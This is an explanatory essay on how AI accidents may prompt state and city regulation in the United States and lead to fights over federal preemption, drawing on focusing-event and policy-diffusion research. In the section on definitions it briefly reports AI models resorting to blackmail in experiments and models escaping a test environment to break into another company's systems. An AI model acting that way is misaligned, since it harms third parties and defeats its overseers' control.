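# AI accidents, state and local regulation, and federal preemption in the United States

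## What do accident, patchwork and preemption mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm that nobody intended, and legislators sometimes respond with rules. In the United States, those rules can come from Congress, the fifty state legislatures, and thousands of cities and counties. When two levels of government regulate the same thing, the higher level's law can displace the lower level's, which lawyers call preemption.

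Two claims connect the accidents to the law. The first is that accidents cause regulation, because when an AI system does visible harm, the public and politicians notice, and a law passes that would otherwise have failed or come much later. The second is that this regulation starts in states and cities and ends in a fight over federal override, because the local rules come to differ and the companies that must follow them ask Washington for a single national rule. Laws prompted by accidents and attempts to override state law don't always occur together, since Congress might never try to displace those laws, or might try to displace others that no accident prompted.

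A patchwork is a set of state and local rules on the same subject that differ in what they require. How much trouble it causes depends on how the rules differ. If one state requires an accident report within three days and another within ten, a company that always reports within three satisfies both. But if one state requires companies to publish the report and the other forbids it, a company operating in both cannot obey both rules. Politicians use the word for either situation. In the executive order he signed against state AI laws in December 2025, President Donald Trump complained of a "patchwork" of 50 regulatory regimes, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. That figure counts governments and doesn't measure how much their rules differ.

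### Accidents, near misses, misuse and disclosures

An AI accident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or nearly does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions an AI system that wiped out all of a company's code. An accident that causes no harm is a near miss, such as when a driverless car does not detect a cyclist and passes within inches of her.

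Misuse differs from an accident because someone intends the harm. Wei and Heim's examples include a financial scam that took $25.6 million with the help of AI. Disclosure of a dangerous capability differs from both, because a developer or researcher shows what a system could do before it has hurt anyone. For example, experimenters demonstrated that AI models can resort to blackmail.

"Unintended" here means not intended by the people who build and run the system. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This counts as an accident because no person directed the break-in.

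These distinctions matter for the claim that accidents cause regulation. A law against sexual deepfakes responds mostly to people who make them deliberately, and a law that follows a laboratory's warning about its own model responds to a disclosure. If both count as responses to accidents, accidents will seem to explain a great deal of AI law, but only because the category includes anything alarming.

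"AI incident" is a wider term than "AI accident" because it also covers misuse. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025. They call a flaw in a system a hazard. When the flawed system interacts with the outside world, a situation arises in which something can go wrong, and an incident is the event that follows, whether it causes harm or only could have. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, however, counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard". The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces both definitions.

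So the car that narrowly misses the cyclist has had an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but has produced a hazard under the OECD's. A statute requiring companies to report "incidents" would cover the near miss if its drafters used the first definition, but not if they used the second. State laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use their own term, "critical safety incident", and do not all define it the same way.

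### Who can make rules

Congress passes statutes, within the powers that the Constitution grants it. Federal agencies write regulations, which bind the public only where Congress has delegated the power to write them. The president can issue executive orders, written directives that mostly tell federal officials what to do. Their legal force can come from the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or from a delegation by Congress, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service. A later president can generally revoke them.

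States start from a stronger position because they hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general power to govern that extends to public health, safety and welfare. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption* that the federal government has no equivalent. A state legislature that wants to regulate chatbots after an accident therefore needs no federal permission and can begin as soon as it is in session.

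Cities and counties get their authority from the state, and how much they get varies. The Brennan Center's *What Happens When State and Local Laws Conflict* contrasts home rule, which gives local governments broad power over their own affairs, with the older and more restrictive Dillon's Rule. Cities can still impose substantial rules on AI. Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions for uses such as unlocking a personal device. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) cites that ordinance as an example of a local law that a federal override could eliminate.

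### The Supremacy Clause

When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution. The clause makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it and the country's treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it binds state judges to them regardless of state law.

Before the Supremacy Clause, under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), it was unclear whether a federal law bound a state's courts if the state had not passed its own law to carry it out. The Constitution Annotated's *Article VI Supreme Law* (2022), part of the official commentary on the Constitution, quotes James Madison's complaint that federal law was merely "recommendatory". One plan before the Constitutional Convention would have let Congress veto state laws. The delegates instead chose a rule for judges to apply, and it still shapes preemption disputes.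 Typically, a company or the federal government asks a court to hold a state law preempted, and the court has to work out what Congress meant.

The Supremacy Clause does not list executive orders, so an order cannot by itself void a state statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State* explains that preemption comes from an act of Congress or from an agency rule that rests on a clear delegation by Congress. An order might displace state law if Congress had already given the president power over the subject, but its authority to do so would come from the statute. The December 2025 order repealed no state AI law. It directed federal agencies to work on steps that could lead to lawsuits against states, new guidance and conditions on federal money, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

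### Express, field and conflict preemption

Express preemption is the plainest form, in which Congress writes into the statute that state law is displaced. For example, if a federal act provided that no state may set testing standards for AI models, a state's testing standard would have no effect.

How many other state laws would be preempted depends on the exact wording of the federal statute. Adkins and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. Congress barred state laws "related to" airline rates, routes or services, and the Supreme Court read the phrase so broadly that it preempted state restrictions on fare advertising. A railway safety statute, by contrast, displaces a state rule only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject. Under that narrower wording, the Court allowed a claim over missing warning devices at a crossing but blocked one over the train's speed, because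 federal speed limits already covered that subject.

In field preemption, a court infers that Congress left the states no room to regulate, even if no statute says so, because the federal scheme is so thorough or the federal interest so dominant. If Congress created an agency that licensed every large AI model from training to release, a court might well strike down a state licence requirement for the same models, even one with the same conditions. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and aircraft noise.

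Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule is incompatible with a particular federal one. If a federal rule made developers keep a newly found security flaw secret for thirty days and a state made them publish it within three, nobody could obey both. Courts also find a conflict when a company could obey both rules but the state's rule would obstruct Congress's purpose. To learn which safety test works best, for example, Congress might let developers choose among several, and a state might then require one of them.

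When a federal statute is unclear, judges can apply the presumption against preemption, which holds that federal law does not displace the states' police powers unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress. Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court as inconsistent in applying it, and since a 2016 decision the lower courts have disagreed on whether it applies to express preemption. Confident predictions about how a court would treat a state AI law under a vague federal statute are therefore probably guesses.

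### One reporting rule, four federal choices

Congress can displace state law to varying degrees. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report every serious accident to it within three days, and Congress then takes up the subject.

| What Congress enacts | What the state may do |
|---|---|
| **Floor:** developers must report within ten days, and states may be stricter | Keep its three-day rule. Relaxing it to thirty days would achieve little, since developers would owe the federal report in ten anyway |
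| **Ceiling:** developers must report within ten days, and no state may require anything more or different | Give up the three-day rule. It could probably copy the ten-day rule into its own law |
| **Ceiling with a savings clause:** the same, except that state child-safety laws stay in force | Keep the three-day rule for accidents that injure children, if a court agrees that this part is a child-safety law |
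| **Moratorium:** for ten years no state may enforce a reporting rule for AI | Enforce nothing until the ten years are up, even if no federal reporting duty exists |

Federal consumer protection laws often set floors. Several statutes on payments and billing displace state laws only where the two are inconsistent, and a state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers better.

Ceilings often bar state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The federal meat inspection law uses this wording, and it preempted California's extra rules for slaughterhouses even though slaughterhouses could follow both sets of rules. Under at least two statutes with similar wording, the Supreme Court has allowed state requirements that match the federal ones, and has let states offer injured people damages for violations where federal law offers none. A ceiling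 can therefore stop a state from adding requirements but still let it enforce ones that match federal law.

A savings clause is a passage in a federal statute that keeps named kinds of state law in force. According to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022), its legal effect depends greatly on the specific words, and sometimes even good wording is not enough. The federal car safety statute has a clause under which meeting federal standards does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, which judges develop case by case. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that the statute did not expressly preempt a suit against Honda, but it still held the suit preempted by implication. A federal AI bill with a savings clause may therefore still preempt some of the state lawsuits that the clause appears to protect.

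With a moratorium, unlike a ceiling, Congress can block state rules without replacing them with its own. In 2025 the House version of a budget bill included a moratorium that would have barred any state "or political subdivision" from enforcing laws regulating AI models or systems for ten years. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies the proposal as express preemption and explains that "political subdivision" included cities and counties.

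It is doubtful that Congress can ban state AI regulation without regulating AI itself. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). How extensive that scheme must be is debatable, because Congress was cutting back its own airline regulation when it barred states from regulating airline rates and routes in 1978.

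### States can override cities too

States can also preempt city laws, and a city has fewer defences against its state than a state has against Congress. According to *The Attack on American Cities*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, states have plenary power over their cities as far as the federal Constitution is concerned, and even home rule usually fails to protect a city from a contrary state command.

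SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI developers, preempts any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 specifically on how those developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles therefore cannot adopt its own rule on that subject, but the provision does not affect a city ordinance on, for example, facial recognition in shops.

Cities' dependence on the state gives them some protection from federal preemption. The Supreme Court has twice read federal savings clauses that mention only "State" law as also protecting local law, once for pesticide ordinances and once for tow truck rules. It reasoned that a state may choose to exercise its powers through its cities.

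## How can an accident change policy?

Many disasters, including deadly ones, lead to no new law. Since the 1980s, political scientists have tried to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't, mostly by studying earthquakes, oil spills, nuclear accidents and epidemics. Their theories suggest that an accident can help cause a new law but is rarely the only cause.

### Kingdon's three streams

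Much of this research builds on *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon wanted to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. He pictured three largely independent streams of activity.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about them through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, and what Kingdon called focusing events. He thought that statistics and feedback were often too weak and that problems "need a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). The push can be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

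The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists may have worked on for years before any politician took an interest. The strongest are well thought out, technically workable and easy to put into practice, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The politics stream covers which party is in power, what interest groups want, and the national mood, meaning elected officials' sense of what the public wants. An election changes this stream, and so can something as small as the appointment of a judge.

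When the three streams come together, a policy window opens for a short time. Suppose an AI system in a hospital chain recommends the wrong doses for dozens of patients, and their injuries draw the state legislature's attention to the problem. If a legislator already has a draft bill on testing such systems, and the governor would sign it, the bill could pass that session. If no one has a draft ready, the legislature might hold one hearing and then return to other business. A governor who opposed the bill would veto it.

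In Kingdon's account, an accident explains a law's timing better than its content, because someone had usually written the content beforehand. But every law that passes had a problem, a proposal and enough votes, so a historian can always find that the three streams met. This makes the account hard to disprove without a stricter definition of which events count.

### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), supplied one. Birkland's definition has several conditions.

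The event must be sudden, because if harm builds slowly, officials and companies have time to prepare for the public's reaction. DeLeo and colleagues point out that suddenness also lets the people responsible say that nobody could have foreseen the event, and so blame chance instead of their own failings.

It must also be relatively rare. A chatbot that invents a legal citation no longer surprises anyone, however much trouble it causes the lawyer.

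People must be able to reasonably call the event harmful, or see in it the possibility of future harm. A near miss can therefore qualify. If an AI agent almost shuts down a power station, legislators can imagine a future outage even if nobody lost electricity this time.

The actual or possible harm must be concentrated on a definable place or "community of interest". An oil spill hurts particular fishing towns, and a dangerous chatbot might mainly hurt teenagers, whose parents then have a reason to organise. When harm is spread thinly over the whole population, no particular group has a reason to lobby state legislators.

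Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. The company may learn of it earlier. If a developer kept an accident secret for a month, giving itself time to prepare an explanation, and then announced it to everyone at once, the accident would still meet the definition.

Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because it is hard to predict how much attention it will draw.

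The book compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a 1998 article, "Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting", Birkland argued that the politics after an event depend heavily on who had already organised around the issue. Scientists and engineers who wanted research money and safer buildings had an established network, and could use each new earthquake to ask for them. Hurricanes had no comparable network, and Congress mostly discussed relief. After an oil spill, environmental groups could press for stricter rules while the industry was on the defensive. Committed groups on both sides of the nuclear power debate fought over what an accident proved.

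An accident can give legislators an opportunity to pass a law that had stalled. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution and led to a statute in 1990. An organised group matters because these opportunities are brief. Legislators who want to act within weeks need a draft bill, a rough idea of its cost, and witnesses who can explain it, and they will probably take these from whoever has them ready.

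However, an event may not change policy if groups on both sides are well organised. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but do not often lead to policy change. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, rival advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem, partly to crowd out others. For instance, one side might blame guns and the other school security.

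### Attention, learning and new law

An accident can affect what legislators discuss, understand and enact, which Birkland treats as separate outcomes. The first, attention, is the easiest to measure. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues counted mentions of several new diseases in the *Congressional Record*, the record of statements on the floor of Congress, and in the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They then estimated how both counts changed with the number of cases worldwide. To compare diseases of very different sizes, they used a rise of one standard deviation in each disease's case numbers, a measure of how much those numbers usually varied.

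| Outbreak | Size of the rise in cases | Reported change in *Congressional Record* entries | Reported change in *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 1.7 million | Almost 70% more | Over 300% more |
| SARS, 2002–2004 | About 685 | 16% more | 32% more |
| Avian influenza | About 8 | 32% more | No statistically clear effect |
| Ebola, 2014 | About 1,526 | No statistically clear effect | 39% more |

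Attention to disease outbreaks did not closely match the harm they caused. Eight cases of avian influenza were associated with more discussion in Congress than 685 cases of SARS. Swine influenza made hundreds of thousands of people ill but had no statistically clear effect on either count. The number of victims in an AI accident may therefore be a poor guide to how much attention legislatures give it.

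The COVID-19 percentages are probably too low. They are the coefficients of a negative binomial regression, 0.706 and 3.394, written as percentages. In the usual form of that model, a coefficient of 0.706 means that entries roughly double, and 3.394 means about thirty times as many stories. The estimates also cover only nine months of the pandemic.

*Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) examines learning after disasters. Researchers distinguish instrumental learning, about whether the government's existing tools work, from social learning, about what the problem is and what causes it. A legislature can pass a law after a disaster without learning in either sense, for example by giving more money to an existing programme that nobody has evaluated.

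Congress enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020. DeLeo and colleagues judge that these laws relieved the effects of the pandemic but did little to prevent another. They see one clear case of instrumental learning, when Congress loosened the limits on how small businesses could spend their emergency loans after the businesses complained. It may be unfair to expect more from Congress while the emergency was still going on. But the distinction between passing a law and learning from an event is useful for AI. A state that responds to a chatbot accident by creating a study commission has paid attention to the accident and passed a law, but it may not have learned anything from the accident yet.

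### Sudden change and fading attention

Unlike Kingdon and Birkland, who start from the event, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the long periods between major changes. Their punctuated equilibrium theory tries to explain why the same institutions usually adjust policy slightly but occasionally change it radically. According to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the theory rests on political institutions and on bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers can process only so much information. Legislators cannot reconsider everything at once. As long as people define an issue in the usual way, the existing policy changes only modestly. When they define it differently and it rises on the agenda, critics can question the basis of the policy.

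A legislature that thinks of chatbots as software might send bills about them to a technology committee, whose members software companies already know well. After a child's death, legislators could treat chatbots as a child safety issue and send the bills to a different committee, which would hear from other witnesses and have much less patience with the companies. Baumgartner and Jones also count important court rulings among the shocks that can cause this kind of change.

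Attention fades, though. Anthony Downs's essay "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) describes a cycle that begins with a problem few people notice. The public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, then increasingly realizes what the solution would cost, and gradually loses interest until it has largely moved on, although the problem may remain. If Downs was right, supporters of a new law do best to pass it before the public starts to consider the cost.

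Downs based his issue-attention cycle on his own perception of public debate. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it with data in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, either at the height of public concern or just after it. Across the areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Welfare, for example, had 11 such changes in the 1930s, 10 in the 1940s, 7 in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 from 1970 to mid-1982.

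This is decent evidence that a burst of attention can have lasting effects. An agency founded during one has a budget, and its staff and the people who depend on it have reasons to defend it later. The evidence for changes in policy is weaker, since a government can rename an office without changing what the office does. Some of the increase may also reflect the general growth of the federal government in those decades.

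### How alarm can grow on its own

Public alarm can also grow without any new evidence. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) described how this shortcut can spread a belief through a whole society.

A striking event usually starts an availability cascade, which has an informational part and a reputational part. In the informational part, people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others, which is often sensible. In the reputational part, people who have doubts keep quiet, or even express alarm, because they want approval. Both make the risk more prominent in public discussion, which makes it seem more plausible, so more people join in.

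Some activists understand this and try to start cascades deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and find them on all sides. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, while environmental groups publicise accidents such as Three Mile Island. Such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a long-neglected problem, but they can also produce bad law. Kuran and Sunstein argue that two American scares did so, one over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York and one over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples.

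"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" proposes insulating civil servants more from sudden public demands and creating an accessible scientific database on risks. The database would help only if scientists knew roughly how large the risk was. They can reasonably be expected to know this for a pesticide, but experts may disagree about a new AI system nearly as much as the public does. It would then be difficult to tell at the time whether a cascade of public alarm was an overreaction or a belated response to a real danger.

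### When crises change regulation

The most direct comparison of crises and their regulatory results is *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, its editors Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) argue that crises don't always change regulation and aren't always needed to change it. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. The federal Acid Rain Program of 1990 was created without a preceding crisis.

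The editors were more interested in how regulation changes than in whether it does. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a conference presentation on the project, lists several ways governments can respond: replacing officials, requiring companies to disclose more, relying on insurers, tightening standards, raising penalties, reorganising agencies or paying for research. These differ greatly in the burden they place on an industry. Two states might both respond to an AI accident, one by making developers report future accidents and the other by making them liable for damages.

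*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), presented at the same conference, discusses what makes a response substantial instead of cosmetic. The first factor is whether the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which fits Kingdon's point about ready proposals. Other factors are the severity of the crisis, identifiable victims and villains, and a persuasive story about what went wrong. Repeated crises add political pressure and give people time to improve their ideas.

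Balleisen also included proximity, which covers similarity as well as distance. A crisis can seem close because the technology or institutions involved resemble one's own. This may be especially important for AI. People in Oregon use the same chatbot that harmed someone in Florida, so Oregon's legislature could treat the accident almost as if it had happened in Oregon.

These factors come from a presentation that Balleisen gave before the book appeared, so they are better read as hypotheses than as results. They are also easier to apply once the outcome is known, especially "effective narrative", because a narrative can be called effective simply because it prevailed.

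Balleisen also observed that crisis-driven change often takes a decade or more, because governments need time to establish causes and then to write and carry out rules. The window for passing a statute may still last only months, even if the agency that carries it out then takes years. The full effects of AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026 are therefore unlikely to be visible yet.

Governments can also prepare in advance to learn from the next crisis. One option Balleisen raised is a permanent, independent investigation body, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, instead of a new commission after each one. Such a body could establish what happened while legislators are still interested.

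### Objections to the theory

Birkland's idea of a potential focusing event lets researchers select events by their features first and then count the results, including the many cases where nothing happened. If researchers called an event "focusing" only after a law had followed it, the claim that focusing events lead to laws would be true by definition. Selecting events first makes the theory testable, though not very predictive. Phrases such as "relatively rare" also leave a lot to the researcher's judgement.

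A related difficulty is that Balleisen and colleagues, as they acknowledge, studied crises that some regulatory change typically followed. This is a sensible way to learn how change happens, but it cannot show how often. Suppose an industry has 200 serious accidents and laws follow ten of them. A book about those ten would make accidents look like a reliable cause of law, even though no law followed the other 190. The editors also quote a 2007 article by Carpenter and Sin, which described the idea that crises spur regulation as so widely held that it remained "virtually unexamined".

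Even a law that follows an accident might have passed without it. If a bill cleared one chamber before the accident and the other a week after, the accident may have come up in speeches but had little effect on the outcome.

The definition also fits slow harms such as epidemics less well than sudden ones such as explosions. DeLeo and colleagues tested it on COVID-19, which took over the agenda of Congress even though it met few of the conditions beyond being rare and harmful. Unlike an earthquake, the pandemic came with some warning, because Chinese officials reported the outbreak at the end of December 2019, three weeks before the United States found its first case. It was also global rather than concentrated in one place, and American health officials knew of it before most of the public did.

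Some researchers place crises on two scales, one for how fast the evidence of harm builds up and one for how long the crisis lasts, rather than treating focusing events and slowly worsening statistics as opposites.

| | Lasts weeks to a couple of months | Lasts many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence builds slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare before a larger outbreak |
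| **Evidence builds fast** | SARS in 2003: a burst of attention, with little learning expected | COVID-19: several policy windows, used at first mostly for relief |

The reply accounts for COVID-19 but makes the theory looser, because almost any harm that gets noticed fits one of the four categories, and an outbreak can move from one to another almost overnight. DeLeo and colleagues accept that neither speed nor duration is enough to produce a new policy, and they offer the scheme as a way to organise thinking. They built it from disease outbreaks, so applying it to technologies still relies mostly on analogy.

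Perhaps the most useful point for AI comes from earlier research on floods. Single events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often after experience has accumulated, and the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions may count too. Looking for the one accident behind a state law can therefore be a mistake, because legislators may have been reacting to several similar cases, including some from other states.

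### Tests for a particular law

Public records can show a good deal about whether an accident helped to cause a given law. The theories and the objections to them suggest six questions:

1. Did the bill, or one much like it, exist before the accident, and did it gain sponsors, hearings or votes only afterwards? If it was already advancing at the same pace, the accident probably mattered little.
2. Did legislators and the public learn of the accident at about the same time, and did hearings, new bills and news stories then rise above their earlier level?
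3. Did an organised group use the accident to promote the bill, and do its sponsors, its witnesses or its text mention the accident?
4. Would the law have applied to the accident, and would it have made the accident less likely or less harmful?
5. Did similar accidents elsewhere lead to no law, and did other states pass similar laws without an accident of their own?
6. Do officials still enforce the law once public attention has moved on?

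## Why would state rules lead to a fight over federal preemption?

When an AI accident makes national news, federal, state and city lawmakers all learn of it at about the same time, but a state or city is still likely to pass the first new law. Once several have done so, the companies that have to comply may prefer to have Congress set the rules.

### Why states and cities act first

States tend to act before Congress partly because there are 50 of them. Suppose Congress and every state legislature each have a 5% chance of passing a law on some AI problem in a given year. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 92%. In reality states watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a state would still usually act first even if no single state were quicker than Congress.

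Many states can pass laws faster than Congress because there are fewer stages at which someone can stop a bill. A federal bill normally needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and in the Senate most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Most state senates can pass a bill by a simple majority, and a city council usually has only one chamber. One party often controls both a state's legislature and its governorship, so the governor is unlikely to veto a bill that the party's leaders want.

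The evidence that one-party control speeds up regulation is weaker than one might expect. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) studied which states passed antismoking laws between 1975 and 2000. In their main models, control by a single party made no significant difference, but liberal governments were more likely to restrict smoking. The measure of liberalism may have absorbed some of the effect of party. A government's policy preferences may matter more than how easily it can pass laws.

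Victims can also reach state politicians more easily. A member of the US House represents over 700,000 people and most state legislators represent far fewer, so parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death can probably get a meeting with their state legislator. It is hard to measure how much this speeds up a law.

Finally, advocates choose where to campaign, and the side that loses at one level of government often seeks preemption at a higher one. Antismoking activists often concentrated on cities, where the tobacco industry resisted least, according to Shipan and Volden (2008) in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. By 2000, about half of the 663 cities with more than 50,000 people had adopted some kind of smoking control. The industry was stronger in state capitals, and it campaigned there for state laws that would stop cities from passing stricter ones, which Shipan and Volden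 describe as an explicit strategy.

### How laws spread, and why they sometimes stop

Policy diffusion is the spread of a law from one government to others that copy, adapt or react to it. A city's law could affect its state's legislature in two opposite ways. In a snowball effect, the city shows that the law is popular and workable, and the state adopts it statewide. In a pressure valve effect, the people who most wanted the law already have it where they live, so they stop campaigning and the state does nothing.

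When Shipan and Volden looked at all states together, local laws had no clear effect on state laws because two opposing effects cancelled out. Local laws made a state law more likely where the legislature was professional, meaning that its members had decent salaries, staff and long sessions, and less likely where it was not. The table gives their estimates for laws on smoking in restaurants, using legislators' pay to measure professionalism and holding other factors at their averages.

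| Legislators' annual salary (2000 dollars) | Yearly chance of a state law if no city has one | Yearly chance if city laws cover half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

A plausible explanation is that full-time legislators with staff have time to study what cities have tried, and ambitious ones want credit for taking it statewide. Part-time legislators may be glad to consider the matter settled. Strong health lobbies had an effect similar to that of professional legislatures, but this was clear only for laws against selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

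A law in Ohio does not reduce demand for a similar law in Indiana, because it does not protect people there. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with an antismoking law was associated with 59% higher odds of adopting one in a given year. Some of that increase may not be due to influence, because neighbouring states also resemble each other in ways that a statistical model can miss.

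Federal activity also affects whether states act. After Congress tied some health grants to action against cigarette sales to minors in 1992, the odds that a state would restrict out-of-package sales tripled. But in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, McCann, Shipan and Volden report that discussion in Congress alone made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own health reforms. They suggest that those states may have hoped Congress would deal with the issue. A long federal debate about AI could therefore discourage some states from legislating even if Congress never passes anything.

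The spread of a law doesn't make the rules uniform. Shipan and Volden counted well over 200 variants of antismoking policy, which they had to group into three broad types before they could compare states. How alike the copies are probably depends on why governments adopt them. Shipan and Volden found evidence of four reasons in the 675 largest cities: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition with nearby cities, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by the state. A city that imitates might copy a text word for word, but one that has learned from others' mistakes has a reason to change it, so learning may make laws more varied as well as better.

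Companies worry about future laws as well as current ones. In the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Decker examines what she calls the proliferation fear, which is that if one state or local law survives a preemption challenge, other places will pass similar laws. The 59% figure suggests this fear has some basis, at least for smoking.

### Why companies ask Congress for a law

Companies that oppose regulation in general may still ask for a federal law once states start to regulate them. The classic account is by Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), as summarised in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007). In that account, the car and soft coal industries faced state air pollution laws that were growing stricter and might become inconsistent from state to state. Both sought uniform federal standards that would displace the state ones, and this helped to produce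 the first significant federal laws on air pollution.

Companies tend to complain both that state rules are inconsistent and that they are too strict, but these are different complaints. A strict rule can be expensive even if only one state has it, and lenient rules can still be a nuisance if ten states each require a different form. One way to tell which matters more to a company is to ask whether it would accept a federal ceiling as strict as the strictest state's law. If it wouldn't, its main objection is to strictness.

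DeShazo and Freeman call the explanation of why industry goes to Congress "defensive preemption theory" and add the other side's reasons for going. When some states began to limit greenhouse gases, environmentalists remained dissatisfied because no state can do much about the climate alone. The states that had acted wanted to spread the cost and help their own industries. Both sides therefore wanted a federal law at the same time, for different reasons. DeShazo and Freeman concluded that state action brings federal action sooner, but they thought it is a poor guide to what the federal law will contain.

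They expected Congress to pass a climate law soon, with a limit on emissions and tradable permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never did, which is evidence against their theory. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) suggests that the outcome depends on which states gain. Around 1970, heavily industrialised states were already cleaning up their air, and federal minimum standards would impose costs on less developed states that competed with them for factories. A limit on carbon dioxide would instead have hurt most states in the short term, because they relied on coal or gas for electricity. Companies and advocates can therefore both demand a federal law and not get one if most members of Congress expect their own states to lose.

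Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, questions the direction of cause and effect, citing a case in which federal law encouraged state law. The federal Clean Air Act had given California special authority over car emissions, and the state used that authority and the expertise it had built up to write its climate rules for cars. Carlson accepts that Elliott and colleagues' account may fit other environmental laws.

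States that oppose preemption also lobby Congress. LeClercq (2025) describes bills that states use to signal resistance, recruit other states and present Congress with a united position, as in the campaign to change the federal rules on daylight saving time. So even if companies agree on the federal law they want, they are likely to face organised opposition from state governments.

### When one state's rule becomes the national practice

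A company that faces a strict rule in one large state may not need Congress, because it can follow that rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002), companies that must meet a large market's strict standards to sell there want their home government to adopt the same standards, so that they can make one product and local rivals bear the same cost.

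The opposite pattern is named after Delaware. A company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states have competed for incorporation fees by relaxing their rules, and Delaware has won. The difference suggests, as a rough test, that a large state can set a strict national practice for AI if its law applies to every developer whose model is available there, but that developers can consider moving if the law applies only to those based in the state.

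The evidence for the California effect is mixed. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used state data from 1977 to 1994 on spending to reduce pollution and found that California played at best a minor role. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer) found a pattern consistent with the effect when developing countries export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. These results are compatible because a car maker gains by building one model for every market, while a factory in Ohio gains nothing from meeting California's limits on smoke.

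American car standards are also a less natural example than they seem, because Congress had already ruled out fifty different standards. Carlson explains that under the Clean Air Act, only California may set its own vehicle standards, and other states must choose between California's and the federal ones.

An AI developer is in some ways like the car maker. It trains one model for the whole country, so it would probably run a safety test that California requires once and use the result everywhere. It could more easily confine a ban on romantic chatbots for teenagers to one state, by switching the feature off there. Even when companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, state laws may still differ. According to a summary of Vogel's work published by the Scholars Strategy Network (2013), multinational companies adopted European product standards worldwide, but only the more progressive American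 states passed similar rules, which left the US market more fragmented.

### A worked example

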